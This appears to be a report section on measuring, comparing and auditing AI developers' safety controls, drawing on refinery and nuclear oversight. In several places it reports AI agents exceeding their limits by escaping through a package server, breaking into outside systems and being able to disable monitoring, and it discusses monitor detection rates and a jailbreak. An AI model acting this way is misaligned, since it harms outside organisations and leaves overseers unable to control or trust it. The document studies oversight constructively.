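Severe accidents still happen. NRDC's *Fires, explosions, and other serious incidents* (2026), a list that the environmental group filed in a lawsuit, includes a March 2026 explosion at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, that people heard 11 miles away, and a large fire in 2025 at the Texas City refinery that BP used to own. A plaintiff's list can't establish a trend, but it does show individual accidents that averages leave out.

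### Do small failures predict large ones?

The tiers are based on the idea that a site with many small failures is more likely to have a large one. This is plausible when the small and large failures involve the same barrier. For example, a refinery whose tank alarms often fail is surely more likely to overfill a tank. The idea is less plausible for totals that combine failed tank alarms with leaking pumps and late training.

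There is little evidence that safety indicators predict major accidents. JPT's *Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries* describes a literature review, initiated by Norway's petroleum safety regulator, that looked for valid and reliable indicators. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, the reviewers examined 174 documents and reported a lack of documented relationships between indicators and the risk of major accidents, and a lack of proven effects from using them. *Process safety indicators a review of literature* reaches a similar view and adds that research papers question even the distinction between leading and lagging indicators. The IChemE Safety Centre, part of a professional body for chemical engineers, recommends tracking process safety but cautions that neither kind of indicator predicts the future.

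The lack of proof is unsurprising. In 2025, the average reporting refinery had 0.84 Tier 1 events, so one site would need decades of data to test whether its near misses predict them, and by then it would have replaced much of its equipment. Researchers can pool data from many sites, but the lower tiers differ so much between sites that pooling is hard to justify. Indicators may well help managers fix weak barriers even if nobody can use them to predict explosions.

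### The nuclear regulator's colours

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, stations inspectors permanently at each plant and can order a plant to shut down. In April 2000, it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process nationwide. Operators reported a common set of performance indicators every quarter, including unplanned shutdowns, the availability of emergency equipment and leaks of reactor coolant. NRC inspectors separately looked for problems that the indicators didn't cover. The NRC rated each indicator and inspection finding by colour.

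One indicator counted unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, which is about a year's running at 80% availability:

shutdown rate = unplanned shutdowns × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor ran.

A reactor with three shutdowns in 8,000 hours had a rate of 2.6, so its indicator was green. A fourth shutdown would have raised the rate to 3.5 and turned the indicator white.

When inspectors found a reactor safety problem, the NRC estimated how much it had raised the yearly chance of core damage. It could do this because analysts had built detailed fault trees and event trees for the plants.

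| Colour | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours | Added yearly chance of core damage from a finding | Response if this was the plant's worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3 | Below 1 in 1 million | Routine inspection; the operator fixes the problem |
| White | Above 3, up to 6 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | Above 6, up to 25 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Broader inspection; closer attention from senior officials |
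| Red | Above 25 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Extensive inspection across the plant, with formal orders possible |

Several white results together could trigger the same response as a yellow one, and the NRC could close a plant whose performance it found unacceptable. Plant managers knew in advance roughly how the NRC would respond to each colour. API's standard sets no comparable consequences for a refinery with a high Tier 1 rate.

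It is hard to say how much the colour-coded indicators improved safety. Unplanned shutdowns had already fallen sharply during the 1980s and 1990s, as operators improved their equipment and training and reviewed one another's plants. The indicators were therefore green nearly all the time from the beginning. The green ratings may mean that the plants were safe, the thresholds were lenient, or operators focused on whatever the NRC measured.

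### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity beside the nozzle. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick, which was not designed to hold back the high-pressure coolant, was still doing so. If the lining had burst, the plant would have lost coolant rapidly and had to rely on its emergency systems.

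The plant's performance indicators were green before the corrosion of its reactor lid was discovered. None of them measured that corrosion. Leakage of coolant from unidentified sources had risen but remained well below the one gallon a minute that the plant's licence allowed. The indicators were accurate about what they measured, but a plant could have a small leak and few unplanned shutdowns while acid dissolved its reactor lid.

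There were other signs. Staff had seen boric acid on the lid during earlier refuelling shutdowns and hadn't removed all of it. Engineers had assumed that the acid would dry into harmless crystals on such a hot surface. Rust was also clogging the filters of radiation monitors inside the containment building, and by late 2001 staff were replacing them every day or two. The filters could have been a very good leading indicator if anyone had asked where the rust came from.

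In early 2001, operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles, which led to the inspection that exposed the cavity at Davis-Besse. The NRC asked operators of comparable reactors about their nozzles, and its staff drafted an order that would have made Davis-Besse shut down for inspection by the end of 2001. But the agency agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC had the power to act and a specific reason to worry, but it compromised with an operator that wanted to keep producing electricity.

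An NRC task force later concluded that the agency, the operator and the industry had all failed to learn adequately from earlier experience. In 2003, the NRC ordered regular inspections of reactor lids at plants of this type. It also gave inspectors more guidance and training on acid corrosion, and in 2006 it began paying closer attention to safety culture in its oversight. These changes relied more on physical inspections and on asking how staff handled warnings than on better numerical indicators. The NRC rated the damage itself red, the worst colour, but only after workers had found it by accident. Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years.

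### Which conditions hold for AI developers?

In these industries, indicators seem to have been most useful where people knew how failures happened, the equipment stayed much the same, companies used the same definitions, many comparable sites existed, and a regulator could act on the results. AI developers fully meet few of these conditions.

HSE's method begins with known failure paths. A chemical company can list wear, corrosion and overfilling because they have damaged tanks for a century. AI developers now know that an agent may escape through a package server, but in early 2026 OpenAI had no category for agents that left one another notes. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant suggests that AI differs from older industries in degree. Engineers had known for years that boric acid corrodes steel, yet they misjudged how it would behave on a hot reactor lid.

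The comparison with other hazardous industries is weakest on equipment. HSE suggests reviewing the set of indicators every few years, and whenever a company introduces a new high-risk process, alters its plant or loses experienced staff. If a developer releases a major model about every 110 days, it will release about ten in three years, and each may count as a new high-risk process. Its yearly counts of escape attempts would then describe different agents, whereas a refinery can compare alarm failures from year to year because its tanks stay the same.

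AI developers lack shared definitions of safety events, but they can develop them, as oil refiners did. Refiners had none when the Texas City refinery exploded, and the American Petroleum Institute (API) published its standard five years later. AI developers don't yet agree on what counts as a loss of control, but they could probably agree sooner on narrower events, such as an agent reaching an outside server without permission. API later changed its thresholds, and AI developers should prepare for similar changes by recalculating old figures whenever a definition changes.

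The shortage of comparable sites will last longer. API had 92 refineries reporting in 2025, and the NRC oversaw about 100 reactors in 2002. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so one unusual company can dominate an average. Developers' millions of agent runs can't replace comparable sites, because runs at one company aren't independent. Oconee may offer a better lesson, which is that when one company discovers a problem, every other company should check for it within days.

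The NRC has permanent inspectors at nuclear plants, common indicators, and the power to close a plant over what they find. No American agency has that combination for AI developers. The White House Accord is voluntary, and California can sue after an incident, which is a slow response to a failing safeguard. API's standard shows that an industry can collect useful data without such an agency. But the NRC's graded response gave a white indicator consequences that the operator couldn't waive.

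### What developers can measure now

The argument for using indicators anyway is that much of an AI developer's safety depends on ordinary work, such as controlling access to servers, responding to alarms and fixing known faults. These tasks are more like maintenance at a chemical plant than research into why a model behaves as it does. HSE also considers its method suitable for other organisations that need to know whether their controls still work.

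A developer could adapt HSE's pairs with little difficulty:

| Control | Lagging indicator | Leading indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Times an agent used a credential outside its task | Share of access changes that someone approved before they took effect |
| Incident response | Emergency steps that failed in an incident or drill | Share of staff who stopped the run correctly in a drill |
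| Known faults | Incidents that involved a fault already on the list | Share of critical fixes completed on time |

The drill indicator follows HSE's own example. HSE chose to measure the share of people who take the right action rather than the share of emergency exercises held on schedule, because the latter reveals little about whether the emergency system works. A developer that only counted its drills could have a perfect score even if the person on call never stopped the agent.

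API's tiers would also work for a firewall. An agent breaking into another company's system would be a Tier 1 event, and an agent reaching the open internet without doing damage would be Tier 2. A blocked attempt would be Tier 3, and the share of runs that began with a planted attempt would be Tier 4. Developers could publish the top two tiers without revealing much about their defences.

These measures don't require a new science of AI risk, and they would have been relevant to the shared credentials, the rebuilt package server and the June alert at OpenAI.

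The objection is that even ordinary controls change when the system they contain becomes more capable. A tank doesn't learn how its alarm works, but OpenAI has disclosed that agents could disable its monitoring. This justifies repeating the tests with every new model and keeping the results separate from claims about how the model itself will behave. It doesn't justify waiting, because a developer that doesn't know how many of its critical fixes are overdue has a problem whichever model it runs.

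## Can companies' safety controls be compared?

A developer may find that 13% of its critical safety fixes are overdue. Its directors can't tell from that figure alone whether the company is careless or whether every developer struggles to fix such faults on time. They could find out by benchmarking, which means comparing companies' practices or results on common criteria.

Comparison also helps directors challenge managers who call a practice impossible. Naver, a South Korean internet company, has promised to retest its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. Nvidia has promised regular safety drills. A director at a larger developer can ask why her company can't do the same. Executives may also dislike ranking below a competitor more than a critical report about their own company.

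But peer pressure can also lower standards. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several developers judge their risks relative to those of competitors. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, for instance, let the company justify a release partly by how little risk it added to what competitors had already created. If one company becomes less careful, the others can more easily justify doing the same. Boards therefore need a fixed standard as well as a ranking.

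### Scoring what companies promise

SaferAI published this assessment in December 2025 and later revised it. Its researchers scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria derived from the method of Campos and colleagues. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may". One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

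| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, at 33%. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, though SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%.

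The last column combines the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the highest-scoring practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow risk committees and internal audit from banking. In risk analysis, even the combined score is only 39%, probably because nobody has yet worked out good methods. Ziosi and colleagues similarly distinguish problems where experts don't agree on a solution from problems where a solution exists but companies haven't applied it. Comparing companies is most useful for the second kind of problem.

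The combined score may be somewhat optimistic. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Such companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

The weakest areas included the search for unknown risks, where nine of the twelve companies scored 0% and none scored above 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

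One criterion is whether a company has set a numerical limit for its safeguards against misuse at each capability threshold, such as letting no more than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 10% on this criterion, and the other ten companies scored 0%. On the matching criterion for limits stated in words, OpenAI scored 75% and Anthropic 50%.

A director needs such a KCI threshold to judge a safeguard, yet the criterion counts for very little in the total. Multiplying the weights at each level gives

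0.25 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.35 × 0.50 ≈ 0.0085,

so a company that went from 0% to 100% on this criterion would raise its overall score by less than one percentage point. A board committee that oversees all decisions involving risk is worth 2.5 points. A company that wanted a better score would therefore do well to set up the committee first, whether or not the committee had any figures to look at.

### Grades from a panel

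The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than written frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades, each in the domains they knew best. The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

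No company scored above a C+. Anthropic ranked first with 2.66, on a scale where 2.0 is a C and 3.0 is a B, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

The institute also sent the companies 35 questions on topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Five companies had also answered the previous edition's survey, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called their participation a win for transparency. xAI stopped replying in 2026 and its rank fell from fourth to seventh, while Meta replied and rose from sixth to fourth. The survey can't explain all of these changes, but answering it gives the panel more evidence and is itself one of the 37 indicators.

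The frameworks assessment and the index agree on the overall leaders but differ sharply on governance:

| Developer | Frameworks assessment, overall | AI Safety Index, overall | Frameworks assessment, governance | AI Safety Index, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | 35% | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 12% | C− |
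| xAI | 16% | F | 16% | F |

Google DeepMind has the worst governance score of these five developers from SaferAI but the third-best grade from the institute's panel. SaferAI checked the company's framework for features such as risk officers, audits and board committees, while the panel considered the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Both are reasonable meanings of "governance", but a director who saw only one result could draw the wrong conclusion about her company.

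The agreement on written frameworks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute assessed that domain using SaferAI's criteria and some of SaferAI's evidence.

### Scores for transparency

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores developers on what they disclose about their models, including the data and computing power behind them. CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses 100 indicators and covers 13 companies. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

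Companies may well have become more secretive, but the index changed at the same time. The 2025 edition was the first to alter the original indicators. It added new ones, made several others harder to satisfy, and scored companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time. In an invented example, nine returning companies fall from an average of 58 to 50, and four new ones average 18. The overall average is then about 40, although the returning companies fell by only 8 points, and some of that fall may come from the harder indicators. The researchers could separate these effects by also scoring the returning companies' 2025 disclosures on the 2024 indicators.

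Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If so, three years of public scores haven't created much peer pressure.

### Do the scores measure safety?

All three exercises rely mainly on public documents, so a company with good controls and few publications can score worse than one with weak controls and a long policy. SaferAI acknowledges this and adds that its criteria measure whether a process exists rather than how good it is. A company could earn credit for a capability threshold set so high that no dangerous model would reach it. A company can also break its promises without losing points. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card after committing to share test results.

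The events of 2026 provide a rough test of such comparisons. SaferAI gave OpenAI and Anthropic the joint-highest score, 43%, for monitoring whether their safeguards still work. But both companies' agents broke into outside systems that year, and the relevant monitors weren't running when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence up to 3 June. OpenAI's agents had used the package server to reach the internet eight days before that date, but the panel could not have known because nothing about it had been published.

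High scores could still be informative despite this, because less open companies may have had more incidents and found fewer of them. The panel's comments were also more useful than its grades. The panel noted that OpenAI's external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. In the month of the attack, the institute published a recommendation that OpenAI assess internal risks before such use begins.

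Small differences in score mean very little because they can depend on how the criteria are weighted. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point in the frameworks assessment, where each of the four groups of criteria counts for 25%. OpenAI would lead by 32.6% to 32.1% if identification and analysis counted for 30% each and the other two groups for 20% each, and neither set of weights is obviously right.

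Readers also can't tell how far the institute's graders agreed, because it keeps individual grades confidential. A company averages 2.0 whether four experts all give it a C or two give it a B and two give it a D, but in the second case its directors should want to know what the experts disagree about. SaferAI's graders discussed their scores until little disagreement remained, so readers can't see how much they first disagreed. However, SaferAI publishes a quotation and its reasons for each of its 780 scores, so a company can check and dispute them.

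Changes to the indicators between editions also affect the institute's ranking. In 2026 it added indicators for major safety incidents and military use. Some reviewers criticised xAI over reports that Grok had produced sexual images of minors, so the new incident indicator may have contributed to xAI's fall. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company's position on superintelligence may matter a great deal, but it isn't evidence of whether its internal safety controls work.

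### Why incident counts can't rank companies

Incidents seem a more direct basis for comparison than documents, but the count depends on monitoring and on the number of runs, and companies may also define incidents differently. In this invented example, company A reports five times as many incidents as company B:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 60 | 12 |
| Monitoring coverage | 90% | 40% |
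| Detection rate | 80% | 30% |
| Estimated true incidents | 83 | 100 |
| Agent runs | 10 million | 2 million |
| Estimated incidents per million runs | 8.3 | 50 |

After correcting for coverage and the detection rate, A has slightly fewer incidents than B in total and about a sixth as many per run. Suppose also that A counts every unauthorised connection to the internet, while B counts only break-ins at other organisations. If 15 of A's 60 incidents were break-ins, and its monitors detect break-ins as reliably as other unauthorised connections, A has about 2 break-ins per million runs, compared with B's 50.

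If B's detection rate comes from catching 6 of 20 planted violations, its true rate could be from about 28 to 126 incidents per million runs. Even 28 is far worse than A's rate, but a ranking by reported incidents would put B first. Publishing such a ranking would reward companies for not looking for incidents. OpenAI, which searched billions of old runs after July, would probably rank below a competitor that had searched none.

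To compare incidents fairly, companies would have to report at least the following:

| Data | Why it is necessary |
|---|---|
| A shared definition of each event, with a counting rule | Ten attempts by one agent could count as one event or ten |
| Agent runs with access to tools, by kind of work | A hacking test is riskier than a spreadsheet task |
| Monitoring coverage for each kind of work | An overall figure can hide an unmonitored activity |
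| Detection rate on planted cases, and how many there were | A rate based on only a few cases is very uncertain |
| Events by severity, and who discovered each one | Discovery by outsiders suggests weak monitoring |
| Events found later in old records | Earlier totals need correction |

Detection rates would be comparable only if companies were tested on equally difficult cases. An independent group could write the cases, adapt them to each company's systems and keep them secret until the test. A gap between 90% and 80% would probably reflect a real difference if each company were tested on 200 cases, but could easily be due to chance if each were tested on only 20.

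### How nuclear operators rate one another

American nuclear operators compare their plants in private through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they set up in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of about 20 people, including experienced staff on loan from other operators. The team spends about two weeks watching people work, inspecting equipment and interviewing staff. It can therefore see whether workers follow a procedure, whereas SaferAI can only see whether a company has published one.

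INPO rates each nuclear plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but at a private annual meeting chief executives learn how one another's plants were rated. An executive whose plant is rated poorly faces peers who understand what the rating means. The ratings also affect what operators pay Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, their jointly owned insurer, which requires INPO membership.

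Peer pressure has sometimes been too weak on its own. INPO privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years. In March 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly criticised the management to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Both the appeal to the board and the regulator's order made a difference. INPO's visitors also missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, so outside experts can miss problems that a plant's own staff have overlooked.

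### Could AI developers do the same?

The Frontier Model Forum is the most obvious host for a similar scheme. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members have already agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The White House Accord's regular meetings could also host the scheme and would include xAI and Nvidia, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the Accord. Either group could agree on definitions of events within months. Rating members would be harder because the host would need permanent staff, access to the companies and a willingness to rate paying members poorly.

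Nuclear operators had stronger reasons to cooperate than AI developers do. In 1979, most of them were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers. They expected an accident at one plant to hurt them all, and federal law can require every operator to help pay for a serious accident at any of them. AI developers compete for the same customers and employees, and one company may gain business from another's incident. They also have no shared insurer and no equivalent of the NRC.

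Trade secrets are a further obstacle. OpenAI would be reluctant to let an Anthropic engineer study its monitors, since she might learn how it trains its models. The visiting team could instead consist of the host body's staff and people who have left the industry. They could examine access controls, alarms and incident records without seeing the training methods. Outsiders from METR and Redwood Research have already found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring during a visit of about three weeks.

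Confidentiality makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it prevents the public from checking whether the scheme works. In 1992, a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had given it voluntarily. AI developers could not count on similar protection in a lawsuit such as California's, where the state might demand a report that had warned of the failure. A sensible compromise would be to keep the detailed reports private but publish which companies take part, when each visit took place and how many serious findings remain unresolved. The ratings should also go to each company's board committee, since a chief executive may not pass on a bad one.

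Antitrust law is a manageable concern if the companies limit what they share. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Comparing how quickly staff respond to alarms shouldn't do that, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Exchanging launch dates, agreeing to delay releases, or letting established companies control a rating that newcomers need for insurance would be much riskier. The companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a planned scheme.

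The companies can start exchanging warnings about faults such as the one in the package server before they have a full rating scheme, since a warning needn't reveal anything about products or release plans. Each recipient would tell the host body whether it had the same fault and how long it took to fix. After a few warnings, directors could compare their company's response times with those of its peers.

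## What can an external audit establish?

The response times and detection rates that companies would compare are their own figures, so directors and officials have good reason to want an outsider to check them. "Audit" can refer to many kinds of outside work, and a good result from one kind may not be evidence of how a company would do on the others.

### Four kinds of outside work

In a model evaluation, outsiders test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. In a test of controls, they check whether a safeguard works, for example by attacking it. In a review of a risk argument, they read the company's case that a risk is low and judge whether the evidence supports it. A certification confirms that a company met a published standard on a certain date or over a certain period.

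METR has done the first three kinds of work, as the list in its *Updates* shows. For the fourth, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) mentions a new offering that combines an accountant's report on a company's security controls with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance.

| Kind of work | Example from 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release | Whether the company's safeguards work |
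| Test of controls | METR and Redwood Research's attacks on OpenAI's monitoring | Whether the safeguard addresses the worst danger |
| Review of a risk argument | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Evidence that the company never gathered |
| Certification | AIUC-1 | Risks outside the standard |

In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this claim. METR criticised the argument but did not find that the risk was high. An evaluation of the same models could have found nothing dangerous without contradicting METR's conclusion.

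### Auditing one control

Suppose a developer has a rule that no agent test may start until the firewall has blocked a planted attempt to contact an outside server and the monitor has reported the attempt. An auditor wants to know whether staff followed the rule from October to December. The figures are invented.

What an external audit can establish depends on its scope. Suppose a company offers an auditor access to its main environment for hacking tests, where 20,000 runs took place. The auditor would also ask about temporary environments and ordinary research, because trouble at OpenAI began in similar settings. If the company refuses access to these, the audit report has to state what the auditor didn't examine.

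Next the auditor needs criteria. "The firewall works" is too vague, so she and the company agree that a run passes if the check came first and the firewall and the alarm both worked. This criterion covers operation but not design, so a firewall with an open package server beside it would pass. She adds a second criterion, that the agent has no indirect route to the internet.

Before examining any run, an external auditor compares the company's list of runs with its computing bills, because a run missing from the list can't be sampled, and the missing runs may be the ones somebody started in a hurry. For the runs she selects, she reads the monitor's original logs instead of the infrastructure team's summary. She also plants a few attempts to bypass the controls, using routes the team doesn't know about.

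If she selects 59 runs at random and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident that the control failed in fewer than 5% of runs. With a failure rate of 5%, the chance of drawing 59 clean runs would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048,

or just under 5%. This is the same arithmetic that a company can use to interpret a record without violations. It sounds reassuring, but 5% of 20,000 runs is 1,000 runs without a working check. A control that fails in 1% of runs also has about a 55% chance of producing a clean sample of 59.

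For a limit of 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 clean runs, since 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05. AI auditors have an advantage over financial auditors who check paper invoices, because a script can read 3,000 logs, or all 20,000, in an afternoon. AI auditors need small samples mainly for questions that require human judgement, such as whether the person on duty responded sensibly to an alarm.

If one of the 59 runs had no check, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 5% to 7.8%. An auditor who wanted to tolerate one exception and still claim 5% should have planned for 93 runs from the start, instead of sampling more after seeing the result. The cause of the exception matters more than the percentage. If an engineer bypassed the script by starting the run by hand, the auditor should look at every manually started run, however few there are.

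The auditor's opinion should state the period, environment and criteria it covers, and any exceptions found. American financial auditors must conclude that a company's controls over financial reporting are not effective if they find even one material weakness, meaning a flaw that could plausibly let a serious misstatement through. AI auditing has no equivalent rule, so one auditor could describe a missing check as a minor exception while another describes the same check as a failed control. The opinion should also lapse if the company changes the audited firewall or starts testing a much more capable agent.

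The last step is to test again after the company has fixed the problem, but AI developers' assessors often don't get to do this. When the British government's AI safety institute tested GPT-5.5, six hours of expert effort produced a jailbreak that worked on all kinds of dangerous requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the repair worked.

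### Levels of assurance

The auditor in the example assumed that the company wasn't trying to fool her. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model from outside, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
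| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; some access to model internals, logs, incident records and staff | Negligence; hand-picked test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the auditor's own monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
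| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, several separate audit teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues think all frontier AI should get at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the leading developers should soon aim for AAL-2. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be practical by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment soon. They describe the costs as very uncertain. Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might carry out such audits, so those contributors have a stake in the recommendations.

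The important step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because at the lower two levels an auditor can catch a careless company but not necessarily a dishonest one. That may be enough for a director who broadly trusts her managers and wants to know what they have missed. It would not be enough for a government checking whether a rival country's developers are keeping to a treaty, the sort of use Brundage and colleagues have in mind for AAL-4.

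They also warn about "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about one part of a company leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor may examine only the best-behaved product, or test settings that the company changes a week later. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and a company may protect its public service well while leaving its model weights exposed. In June 2026, an auditor could have written an accurate and favourable report on ChatGPT's safeguards while OpenAI's agents were taking over a package server in an environment without them.

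### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced the first phase of its programme of embedded assessments, in which outsiders work with a company's internal systems and staff. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms more fully and quotes OpenAI and Apollo at length.

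| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Reports expected; redaction terms unclear |
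| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers | No public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

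Apollo has the broadest task. It will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it inside OpenAI, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could detect it. The third claim will be hard to establish, since Apollo would have to rely on OpenAI's records and estimate how many attempts the monitors missed.

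METR can choose its own priorities within the selected training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests, which is useful because a gap in them would affect every later result. OpenAI and Transluce hope to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, including a look at how test results affect releases. Goodfire's task looks closer to consulting than auditing, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

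Thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious omission, since the Accord calls for an outsider to assess whether controls operate as intended. Apollo's work on detection covers part of that. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of monitoring, which would properly test a control, but they haven't settled its scope.

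Critics have mostly compared the agreements with Sam Altman's September promise that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", which the agreements clearly don't provide. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the American broadcaster NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Messages matter because some failures leave little trace elsewhere. An assessor who wanted to know why staff let a suspicious evaluation continue in June would learn more from their conversations that day than from any version of the model.

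OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Companies also have a legitimate worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and attackers target the evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks are a stronger reason to make assessors use company devices on company premises, as METR and Redwood Research did in their pilot at OpenAI, than to let companies decide whom the assessors may talk to.

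### Anthropic's evaluators and METR's reviews

Anthropic promised embedded evaluators before OpenAI did. It chose staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models will behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources (CNBC, 2026). It was also talking to METR and other nonprofits about pilots that the nonprofits would fund themselves.

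More is known about METR's separate reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For its March review of the company's argument about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the report. METR expected Anthropic to publish an updated version after that review, and again after the May review, so such reviews can change what a company tells the public. In the autumn, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review of that report but had not done so when thezvi (2026) discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

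From 12 August to 29 October, METR researchers examined data on Anthropic's training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

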